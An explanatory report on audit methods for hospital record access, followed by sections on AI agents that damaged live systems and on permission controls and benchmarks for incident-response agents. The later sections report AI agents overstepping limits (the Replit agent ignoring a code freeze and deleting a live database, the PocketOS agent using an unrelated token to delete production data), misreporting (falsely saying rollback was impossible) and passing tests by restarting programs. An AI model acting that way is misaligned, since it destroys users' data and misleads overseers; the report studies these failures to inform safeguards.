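A hospital that lets staff open almost any record has to find improper access afterwards. In *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle propose relying even more on later checks. Their system checks little in advance beyond the user's identity. Staff authorise their own exceptions, and an auditor can later require them to prove from logged evidence that they were entitled to act.

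Hospitals can find misuse in access logs only if the logs are good and somebody uses them. Cruz-Correia, Boldt and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails*, interviewed IT managers at Portuguese hospitals. The managers had used their access logs very rarely or never, and didn't think it was their job to control who read patient data. The researchers obtained seven logs and judged only three complete. Even so, hospitals have the best published research on picking out a few improper accesses from many legitimate ones.

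### Reading every entry, or a sample

The most thorough method is to read every entry. A reviewer looks for the work that required each access and questions the employee if she finds none. Large hospitals have far too many entries for this. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don't Access That Medical Record If You Don't Have To* (2018) gives an average of over 30 million accesses a day. At ten seconds each, reading them would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days.

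A hospital can instead draw entries at random and investigate those properly. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accesses are improper. A random sample of 1,000 will contain one of them on average, and has a more than one in three chance of containing none. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch individuals. But it can turn up kinds of misuse that nobody thought to look for, and a large enough sample gives an estimate of how common misuse is.

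### Rules about who is looking at whom

Rules direct reviewers to the accesses most likely to be improper. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that flags staff who open the record of a colleague, a relative, a neighbour or a VIP. Such a system works roughly like this:

1. The hospital decides which relationships are suspicious.
2. Software combines personnel data, such as surnames and home addresses, with the access log.
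3. It flags each access that matches a rule.
4. A privacy officer checks whether the employee had a work reason.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) tested rules of this kind on one week's log of 8 million accesses. Some flags came up more often than the researchers expected in theory. Five simple reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the flagged accesses. The rest weren't necessarily improper, because five reasons can't cover all the work of a hospital. A nurse who opens a colleague's record may be caring for that colleague.

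Rules also miss any relationship that the hospital's data doesn't contain. An employee's former partner, with a different surname and address, would match none of them.

### Statistical models of unusual behaviour

A statistical model combines many weak clues into one score for each access. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering*, started from 34.1 million accesses at two Boston hospitals over six months in 2009. They built and tested their model in these steps:

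1. Security officers investigated 1,504 accesses and labelled each as a violation or safe.
2. The researchers described each access by facts about the employee, the patient and any link between them, such as a shared surname.
3. The model learned which combinations of facts went with violations. It borrowed a technique from film recommendations, which predicts what one person will do from the behaviour of similar people.
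4. The researchers had it score labelled accesses that they had held back from training.

One way to grade such a model is to measure how often it ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen safe access. Guessing would score 0.5. Standard models scored about 0.97 here, and the new one about 0.99.

These scores are hard to trust as a forecast because of how the accesses were labeled. The officers had tended to pick out suspicious employees and then label a sample of each one's accesses, so each employee's accesses in the data were either all misuse or all legitimate. An otherwise honest nurse who looks up her sister once would be harder to spot. Labeling also takes a lot of work. Each label could require several phone calls, an interview with the employee's supervisor and searches in other systems, and officers could seldom handle more than a few hundred cases per review period.

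The security officers valued the patterns the model revealed more than its extra accuracy. For example, the model rated it as highly suspicious when staff opened the records of patients who had died more than a year earlier, especially if those staff opened over 200 records a day.

Other models need no labels. Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, trained one to reproduce normal accesses and flag any access it reproduced badly. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of misuse caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The logs were synthetic, and the researchers acknowledge that tests on real logs are rare. Yeng and colleagues also used simulated logs. In their main comparison, 65.5% of the alerts from the most precise algorithm were correct, while a different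 algorithm caught the most misuse, 97.7%. Whoever creates a simulated log decides what misuse looks like in it, so these results may not hold in a real hospital.

### Why most alerts can be false

Because improper access is rare, most of the accesses a detector flags can be legitimate even if it did well in a test. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accesses are improper, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 90 improper accesses and 999 legitimate ones.

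| | Improper | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, about 8%, are real. An officer who investigates them all will clear 11 accesses for every one she confirms, and she may start to expect each new alert to be false. For half of the alerts to be real, the share of legitimate accesses that the detector wrongly flags would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

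On Menon and colleagues' labelled data, where about one access in eight was a violation, about 93% of the same detector's alerts would have been correct. Its results would have been better only because that data has far fewer innocent accesses for each violation, so there are fewer to flag by mistake.

Accuracy, the share of all accesses that a detector classifies correctly, is even less informative. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports an accuracy of 0.9896 on test data from a British hospital. The detector in the table has an accuracy of 0.9899, even though 92% of its alerts are false. Software that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 0.999 on the same accesses.

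A hospital with 50 uses of emergency access a month doesn't need a misuse detector, because one person can review them all in about 17 hours, at 20 minutes each. The reviewer may misjudge some uses, but she won't skip any because software gave them a low score.

### Removing the accesses that have an explanation

Explanation-based auditing starts from the legitimate accesses. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, observed that a hospital's own data usually contains the reason why somebody opened a record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why he looked at her file. Their method works as follows:

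1. The software takes one entry in the access log, which names an employee and a patient.
2. It searches the hospital's other data for a chain that connects the two, such as an appointment, a prescription or an X-ray request.
3. If the chain fits an approved type of explanation, the software attaches a plain sentence, such as "Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave".
4. People examine what is left.

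The software can find types of explanation automatically by searching for chains that account for many accesses, and an administrator approves the ones that make sense. The hospital's data often lacks information about who works with whom, so the software also infers working groups from staff who open the same patients' records. A patient's appointment with Dr. Dave can then explain an access by his nurse.

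Fabbri and LeFevre tested this on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients.

| Explanations used | Accesses explained |
|---|---|
| An earlier access by the same employee, or the patient's appointment, visit or document with that employee | 90% of all accesses |
| The same, plus inferred working groups | Over 94% of all accesses on the seventh day |
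| Appointment, visit or document only | About 11% of first accesses |
| Longer chains, with working groups and data on tests, medicines and X-rays | About 73% of first accesses on the seventh day |

Most of the 90% comes from treating an earlier access as an explanation for a later one. That is reasonable for a doctor who returns to a patient's file, but it also means that if a clerk opens his neighbour's record without a reason on Monday, opening it again on Tuesday counts as explained. A hospital should therefore accept a repeat access only if it can explain the first one, so the figures for first accesses are more useful.

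The test also involved no known misuse. Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with fake accesses that paired employees and patients at random, then checked how many fakes the software explained. Only about 0.03% of the possible pairs occurred in the real week, so a random pair is easy to spot. Actual snoopers may choose a colleague or a celebrity who is a patient on their own ward, where the inferred working groups could explain the access. Even with random fakes, adding the data on tests, medicines and X-rays reduced the share of real accesses among those explained through one level of working groups from about 93% to 66%.

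Removing explained accesses can still make alerts much more reliable. If explanations removed 94% of the legitimate accesses in the example of 100,000 and none of the improper ones, the same detector would raise 90 real alerts and about 60 false ones, so 60% would be real, up from 8%. If the explanations also wrongly covered half of the improper accesses, the detector would catch only 45 of the 100. Both results assume that the detector does as well on the unexplained accesses as on the rest. It may do worse, because legitimate work that leaves no trace elsewhere can also look unusual. At Michigan, nurses who helped with drips all over the hospital were among the staff whose accesses the software most often failed to explain.

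There are still too many unexplained accesses to read. At Michigan's volume, 6% would be about 270,000 a week. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) presents a commercial product that grew out of this research. Its developer reports that it filters out 95–99% of accesses, but even 99% would leave 45,000 a week. The product therefore also ranks the remaining accesses by suspiciousness, which brings back the problems of statistical models on a smaller scale.

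### The fine for a Dutch hospital

In January 2018, a well-known Dutch person was a patient at HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague. The hospital reported a data breach to the Dutch privacy regulator on 4 April. Its internal investigation found that 197 employees had opened the patient's record, 100 of them improperly, a number the hospital later corrected to 85. These 85 employees were not involved in treating the patient or in the related administration.

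The hospital's log was good enough to identify the people who had looked at the celebrity's record. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the regulator's decision on the fine, the hospital's internal report described regular spot checks on whether staff were using records properly, with an investigation whenever there was doubt. The report presented the inquiry into the celebrity's record as an example, but the checks hadn't stopped dozens of people from looking at it.

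Random checks are unlikely to catch misuse concentrated on one patient. HagaZiekenhuis had about 28,500 admissions in 2017. If it had picked 100 admissions a year at random and checked who had opened each record, the chance of picking the celebrity's admission would have been about 0.35%. A rule that flagged all access to celebrities' records would have flagged all 197 employees who opened this one, and 43% of those flags would have been correct.

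The regulator inspected the hospital in October 2018. Its investigation report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis* (2019), found that the hospital did not check its logs regularly enough for signs of improper access and did not enforce two-factor sign-in, which the Dutch standard for health information security requires. The report found no violations in the hospital's access rules, logging or efforts to make staff aware of security.

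In June 2019, the regulator fined the hospital €460,000. Both failings had lasted from January 2018 until the decision, so the hospital still wasn't reviewing its logs adequately more than a year after the scandal. The regulator also threatened a penalty of €100,000 for every two weeks the failings continued after 2 October 2019, up to €300,000. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that the hospital promised improvements but objected that the fine was much too high. A court reduced the fine to €350,000 in 2021, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of European privacy fines.

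OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, had the same weakness as HagaZiekenhuis. *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records* (2021), a notice from the EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators, describes a €440,000 fine for the hospital, which from 2018 to 2020 had not properly checked who opened which records.

### When review discourages misuse

Review can also prevent misuse if staff expect to be caught and face consequences. A log alone gives them little reason to expect either. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a hospital where a scheme to sell patients' personal information went on for three years because nobody monitored staff access. Once the hospital had reason to suspect misuse, the log helped secure guilty pleas.

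Random checks are a weak deterrent unless they are frequent. If a hospital checks 1% of accesses, an employee who opens a neighbour's record once has a 1% chance of being checked. Doing so every month for a year raises the chance to only about 11%, and the reviewer must then recognise the access as improper.

An employee who knows the rules can also avoid them. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) criticises alert-ranking methods that ignore this, since an attacker may choose the kind of misuse that auditors leave until last. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) treats auditing as a game between the hospital and a potential offender. The system raises alerts immediately, but auditors examine only some of them later, so a warning at the moment of access could make the offender more aware of the risk of an audit.

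The best evidence that warnings work comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022). Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large American medical centre detected 444 employees opening records improperly. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night, saying that it had identified the access and that it was a privacy violation. Only four of the warned employees (2%) did it again during the trial, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who got no email.

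The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warning worked without actual punishment. Employees could reasonably have expected punishment, though, and staff might learn to ignore warnings if a hospital sent them for years without ever following up. In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as before, so the email mainly stopped people from returning to a record they had already opened. The trial provides no evidence on whether warnings deter a first offence, or a thief who expects to be caught eventually and wants to copy as much as possible before then.

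The size of the effect is also uncertain. One of the three researchers worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised but also describes choosing at random who got the email. The figures include only violations that the system detected, so they would miss cases where a warned employee asked a colleague to look instead.

In several prominent cases in South Australia, clinicians lost their jobs over improper access, according to Haysom (2025), *Interview with SA Health CMIO*. After the research at the Boston hospitals, one employee faced dismissal and others received warnings and further training. The hospitals found that some staff hadn't known they were forbidden to open relatives' records. Telling these employees the rule would probably do more good than making them more afraid of being caught.

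### Matching emergency sessions to incidents

An operations team can use explanation-based auditing too, with incidents in place of appointments. It has an easier task than a hospital if engineers seldom use emergency access, because software can gather the evidence for each session and a person can still read every one. The comparison could run like this:

1. **Incident.** Find the incident number attached to the session and confirm that the monitoring system recorded a real fault.
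2. **Time.** Check that the session began after the fault did and ended soon after the repair.
3. **Systems.** Compare each system the engineer opened with those affected by the fault.
4. **Actions.** Check whether each command helped to diagnose or repair the fault.
5. **Remainder.** Ask the engineer about anything that doesn't fit.

In the imaginary online shop, the engineer's repair would pass every check, but viewing the refund settings would fail the third because the refund service was working normally. Engineers often have to look at working systems to rule them out, so failing this check is a reason to ask the engineer for an explanation, but it doesn't prove misuse.

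If the engineer who used the access also writes the list of affected systems, she can add any system she wants to open. The monitoring system's alerts are better evidence because they are harder to alter. An earlier emergency session on the same system should not count as an explanation either, because that session may also have been improper, as when someone snoops in the same patient's record twice.

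Matching works worst when someone misuses access during a real incident. Suppose payments fail and an engineer opens the payment database to find out why. While she is there, she copies the card details of 5,000 customers. The incident is genuine, and her access matches it in both time and system. Only the fourth check could catch her, and only if the log records which data she read and how much.

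An insider can also cause a small fault in the system he wants to enter, so that the monitoring system raises a real alert and his emergency session matches it. To detect this, a reviewer would have to investigate how the fault began and look for people whose emergency sessions repeatedly follow unexplained faults. With 50 sessions a month, it could take a long time to distinguish such a pattern from chance.

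## Production failures caused by AI agents with operators' permissions

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents without formal break-glass access damaged several live systems. They used the standing access of the people they worked for, or a credential they came across, and no second person reviewed their actions beforehand. The agents never opened an emergency session, so reviewers had no session with a start time, stated reason and requester to match to the incident.

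### Kiro and the AWS cost service

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, had an outage in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that it lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent AWS launched in July 2025, make certain changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

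Deleting and rebuilding a live service can cause an outage that lasts until the rebuild is finished, though it is often a sensible way to repair a test system, which no customer depends on. Nobody has published what Kiro was supposed to fix, but a senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the AI "resolve an issue without intervention", which makes this the closest of the well-documented cases to incident response.

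Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved didn't need it.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It had also told the Financial Times that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

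That explanation is incomplete. A broad role determines what a command can do once it runs, but it wouldn't normally disable authorisation requests. Presumably somebody either approved the deletion or had turned the requests off, and Amazon hasn't said which.

The two sides also disagree about a second outage, which three employees linked to an older tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later wrote in a post that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". These statements could both be true if something did go wrong but AWS's own services kept working. The second case is too poorly documented to be strong evidence.

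Amazon's new safeguards include staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, a form of multi-party authorization. Peer review can catch a bad plan from an engineer or agent with the right permissions, which correcting the misconfigured role would not do. Amazon hasn't published its internal postmortem, so outsiders don't know what was in the logs or how engineers restored the service.

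### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with it in July 2025. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which SaaStr said held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that it also had instructions to show every proposed change first. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands anyway.

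The agent could do this because Replit used a single database for both testing and live data at the time, which Lemkin hadn't realised. His freeze was only a request typed into a chat. A conventional release system can enforce a freeze by rejecting new releases, but SaaStr found that nothing in Replit could enforce one. Lemkin was supposed to approve each change, but the agent could act without his approval.

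The agent then replied, incorrectly, that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore the database and that every earlier version was gone. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback covers. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered data he would have lost if he had believed the agent. His posts about the deletion and the recovery, reproduced by LatestLY, both date from 18 July, so he may have had the data back within hours.

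The public evidence consists mostly of Lemkin's screenshots of these conversations. Fortune (2025) quotes one reply in which the agent described destroying "months of work in seconds". A database command could plausibly take seconds, but "months" is hard to reconcile with a nine-day-old project. A reviewer would need the database log to establish which commands ran and when.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". According to NDTV, he offered a refund and promised a postmortem. Replit began separating test databases from live ones and announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but can't make them. It also gave the agent access to internal documentation to reduce the chance of it misinforming users about recovery. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the live database but can't modify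 the original. Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app and approves them.

### A token in an unrelated file at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an AI agent deleted the company's production data on Friday 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.

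The agent searched for another credential and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent used the token to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, to delete the storage volume that held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

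Railway's system did not require confirmation before deleting the volume. Abdelwahab, giving the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the token was valid, so Railway carried out the request as it would have for any customer's script. A deletion made through Railway's website could have been undone within 48 hours, but one requested directly by software took effect immediately.

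The deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable on screen, though they still existed, so Crane restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning rental firms had customers at their counters and no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway also kept separate disaster backups off site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane on Sunday. Most of the disruption therefore came from waiting for someone who knew that the backups existed and could use them.

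Crane complains that every Railway token had full power over an account. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Neither account is quite complete, because even Railway's narrowest token could do anything within one environment, according to The Daily WTF, a site about software mistakes. PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains, but even the narrowest one for production could still have deleted the production database.

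Both companies published the command the agent sent, so there is little doubt about what happened to the volume. But the request alone doesn't show whether an agent or a script sent it, much as the log of a shared emergency account doesn't show who used it. Evidence of the agent's reasons is much weaker. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed rules it said it had broken and stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. One of the rules it quoted forbids destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so it didn't literally cover a request to a hosting company. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises skepticism about such self-reports. A language model can write a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it matches what led to the command.

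Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a week later that deletions requested by software would also be reversible for 48 hours. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so this would have let him recover his data. An alert alone wouldn't have saved it, because nobody can read one and intervene in nine seconds. The 48-hour window helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, and it doesn't protect against an agent that copies or quietly alters data.

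### Later reports

Similar but less detailed accounts have appeared since. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes a developer whose agent, running Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data. The mix-up resembles the one at PocketOS, but nobody seems to have independently confirmed the developer's story.

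In October 2026, Landymore reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the "production server", which in television may simply mean the server used to make the programme.

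In the forum post *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo wrote that he had asked Railway's own agent to analyse a connection error, and that it deleted his database and created an empty one. His account is unconfirmed, which limits its relevance to emergency repairs. Abdelwahab states that this agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review before it takes effect. It is unclear from the post whether the customer approved a change without understanding it, the safeguard failed, or the deletion happened before the safeguard existed.

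In other recent failures, AI played a part but no agent acted on a live system. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) links some outages in November 2026 to patches for security flaws that AI had found. IT teams were rushing to install the patches, and some of them caused system failures. Those outages are better evidence about the risks of emergency changes than about agents' permissions.

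### Faulty judgement or faulty permissions

Amazon blames the permissions, while Crane blames nearly everyone, including Cursor for its agent's choice and Railway for allowing it. Readers can test both diagnoses by imagining one factor changed at a time and asking whether the damage would still have happened.

| Case | Same permissions, better judgement | Same judgement, tighter controls |
|---|---|---|
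| Kiro | The agent looks for a repair that keeps the service running | A colleague reads the plan and rejects it |
| Replit | The agent obeys the freeze | The agent can alter only test data |
| PocketOS | The agent reports the mismatched credential and stops | The token works only for domains, or the deletion can be undone |

Either change would probably have prevented the damage in each case. Damage requires both a destructive command and a system that allows it to run, so both diagnoses can be true.

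Good evidence supports blaming these failures on permissions. Abdelwahab confirms that Railway would have carried out the same request from any script. Conventional software also fails in this way. For example, the program behind Cloudflare's February 2026 outage had permission to act on the wrong list.

Anyone with the same permissions could have caused these failures, but few engineers would have run destructive commands on a live database after being told eleven times to change nothing. An engineer who found a colleague's token in an unrelated file would usually know not to use it to delete something. Abdelwahab, whose company has an interest in blaming the agent, argues that people generally know why they are running a command, while an agent acts on an interpretation of its task that can drift.

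Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It gave no figures, and the comparison depends on whether it counts mistakes per command or per day. Suppose one command in 10,000 is destructive, whether a person or an agent runs it. By the formula that Czapiński and Wolafka used for teams of engineers, a person who runs 50 commands a day has about a 0.5% chance of running at least one destructive command that day, while an agent that runs 1,000 has about a 9.5% chance.

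By the same arithmetic, the agent's daily risk would fall to about 1% if the model made a tenth as many destructive choices, or if controls blocked nine out of ten destructive commands. Doing both would reduce it to about 0.1%, provided that the controls still blocked nine out of ten of the remaining destructive commands. All these rates are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. The known cases aren't enough to estimate them, because people post about a deleted database but not about the thousands of tasks that went well.

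The companies mostly repaired the controls. Amazon required peer review, Replit separated the databases and Railway delayed deletions. These repairs don't prove that the permissions were the main fault. Railway makes neither Cursor nor Claude, so it couldn't have improved the agent's choices. Controls are also easier to verify. An engineer can determine by testing whether a token can delete a volume, but no test can establish that a model will never choose to delete one. Crane similarly concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" after his agent ignored written rules.

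The PocketOS case exposed a weakness in tighter permissions. Crane's agent was working in staging, and a review of its assigned task would have found nothing alarming. But the agent could use every credential it could read on the machine, including one with power over the whole hosting account. To know what an agent can do, an organisation therefore has to search the files the agent can read as well as the list of permissions it has granted.

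## What AI incident-response agents may do and how well they perform

Microsoft and AWS both sell incident-response agents. Each agent has its own identity, so a company can give it fewer permissions than its engineers have. Kiro, by contrast, inherited an engineer's permissions. Microsoft's and AWS's agents differ most on whether they may ever change a live system without approval.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

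Azure SRE Agent signs in to Microsoft's cloud with a managed identity, a software account whose credentials Azure manages. According to Microsoft, the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that this identity's permissions allow. Commands that only read information run immediately. For commands that change something, the company chooses a run mode. In Review mode, the agent proposes the change and waits for an administrator to approve it, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change without waiting for approval. A company that only wants monitoring can choose a read-only mode.

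*Run Modes*, a developer's demonstration of the product, shows how the agent responds in two modes when a wrong setting breaks an online checkout. In Review mode, the agent names the setting and offers to reset it, with Approve and Deny buttons. In Autonomous mode, it reports that it has already reset the setting and that the checkout works again. The demonstration recommends Review mode for production incidents.

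The run mode determines only whether the agent needs approval before acting. The agent's reach depends on its identity's permissions, which Microsoft treats as a separate condition. The identity keeps those permissions between incidents, so they are standing access. They need care because Microsoft's examples of commands the agent can run include one that assigns access roles. If a company let the identity assign roles and chose Autonomous mode, the agent might expand its own access without approval. Companies can also set approval rules for individual tools, which may reduce this risk.

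If the agent's identity lacks a permission, the agent can use an administrator's. Microsoft explains that a "Grant permissions" button then replaces "Approve action". The agent uses the administrator's credentials for that one operation, then returns to its own identity and reports who granted the permissions. This resembles just-in-time access. Microsoft notes that the same rule applies when an incident starts the agent automatically, so a company that wants a person to authorize every change can give the agent a read-only identity.

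Microsoft illustrates these settings with one incident. An application has the wrong connection details for its storage, and the agent finds the fault. A junior support engineer asks the agent to fix it, and the agent drafts a plan to correct the setting and restart the application. Her role doesn't let her approve the plan, so the agent sends it to an administrator. Once he approves it, the agent carries out the plan under its own identity.

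### AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent

AWS's agent investigates using a role that AWS recommends making read-only. It can see performance figures, logs, descriptions of databases and server clusters, past configurations and the record of who did what in the account. Until August 2026, the only changes it could make were opening tickets and support cases. According to its *What's new*, AWS added "directed actions", which include changes to live resources, on 25 August. They are off by default, and a company that turns them on must also give the agent a second, more powerful role.

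AWS's standard policy for that second role allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials. The agent never gets all of this power at once, though. A repair goes roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps for reversing it.
2. The agent's run pauses until a person approves or rejects the proposal.
3. AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation on the approved resources.
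4. The agent checks that the action is safe to apply, carries it out and confirms that the problem has gone.

The temporary credentials can cover only the operations on AWS's list of supported operations. The agent also refuses to delete resources or change the limits on its own permissions, even if the company's policy allows it and an operator approves. It would therefore have refused a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

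Takayama (2026), an outside engineer, tried the new feature on two faults from an AWS demonstration in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. Takayama first deleted a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and wrote a plan to restore the rule, but couldn't carry it out because opening a firewall wasn't a supported operation. For the second fault, a broken network route, the agent asked for approval, added the route and restored the application.

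Takayama both requested the repair and approved it, whereas in Microsoft's example one person made the request and another approved it. Approval by the requester can catch an agent's mistake, but it isn't multi-party authorization between people, and it does little to stop a dishonest operator.

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its own, or an administrator's for one operation | Its own roles, with temporary credentials for each approved change |
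| May read | Whatever its identity's permissions allow | Whatever its roles allow, such as logs and past configurations |
| May change | Whatever its identity's permissions allow | Supported operations only, and no deletions |
| Needs approval | For every change in Review mode | For every change to live resources |
| Can act alone | Yes, in Autonomous mode | To investigate, but not to change live resources |
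| On record | The agent's actions, and who lent permissions | The agent's steps, each request and who approved it |

AWS keeps a journal of the agent's reasoning and actions that the agent can't edit afterwards. A reviewer can confirm the actions using CloudTrail, AWS's separate log of requests, but the stated reasoning deserves less trust because it is only a self-report, like the PocketOS agent's. In December 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*, the company documented a way to run a repair plan one stage at a time, stop it and roll back its changes.

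Neither product has a separate setting for giving its agent break-glass access. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* uses the term for manual procedures that people follow when the agents fail.

### Results on 90 test incidents

Approval requirements are easier to relax if the agent is usually right. The most informative recent test is *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran small working applications, such as a hotel booking site, on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage programs across servers. They caused 90 different failures, one at a time, and let each agent try every problem three times.

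The agent could read logs and performance figures and run commands that changed the system. It submitted a written diagnosis and then tried to repair the fault. A language model graded the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault began, what it was and how far it had spread. The model's verdicts matched a human expert's in 95% of a sample of 100. Software checked the repair by testing whether the fault was gone and the system was healthy.

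Each test also had a version with noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances such as an unrelated program restarting. Each cell below gives the result without noise, then with it.

| Agent and model | Found the cause | Repaired the fault | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
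| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents, while Stratus is a research system built for operations. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones probably do better. The makers of two later products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, have used SREGym in their releases.

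Without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5% of the failures, but it both diagnosed and repaired only 54.8% correctly. About 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. In some of those runs, the agent noticed that the failure persisted and revised its diagnosis. In others, it recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy without finding the cause. A company that checked only whether service came back would approve these repairs and might leave the underlying fault in place.

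Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. Clark and colleagues found that the agents took the first plausible anomaly to be the fault. Some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the anomaly they were pursuing.

The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that older tests lacked. One was a disk that sometimes failed to read data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application every time, and neither proposed checking the disk. Others were metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone. For example, a short slowdown makes requests time out, and every program retries at once, which keeps the system too busy to recover. No agent identified both interacting causes in any of these problems.

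In tests on the 13 new problems, Claude Code completed both diagnosis and repair in 28.2% of 39 runs without noise and 48.7% of 39 runs with it. Noise shouldn't help, so the difference probably comes from the small number of runs. The small number also makes the ranking of agents on these problems uncertain, although all of them scored below 50%.

Earlier tests are now less informative about the best agents. AIOpsLab and ITBench also used live systems with deliberate faults, but most of their problems had one fault in an otherwise quiet application. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83.3% of the problems that Clark and colleagues took from these two tests. Poor repairs could also pass the older tests. In ITBench, an agent could pass eight of the 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs, which cleared the alert but left the defect.

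### Undoing a failed repair

If an agent will sometimes choose the wrong repair, a system that can reverse its attempts limits the damage. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research, describes how Stratus does this. Its designers, Chen and colleagues, borrowed the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either succeeds or leaves no trace. In outline, such an agent works as follows:

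1. It records the state it is about to change and measures how serious the failure is.
2. It makes a change.
3. It measures the failure again.
4. If the change has made things worse, it restores the recorded state before trying something else.

The rule for keeping a change is

**severity after the change ≤ severity before it**

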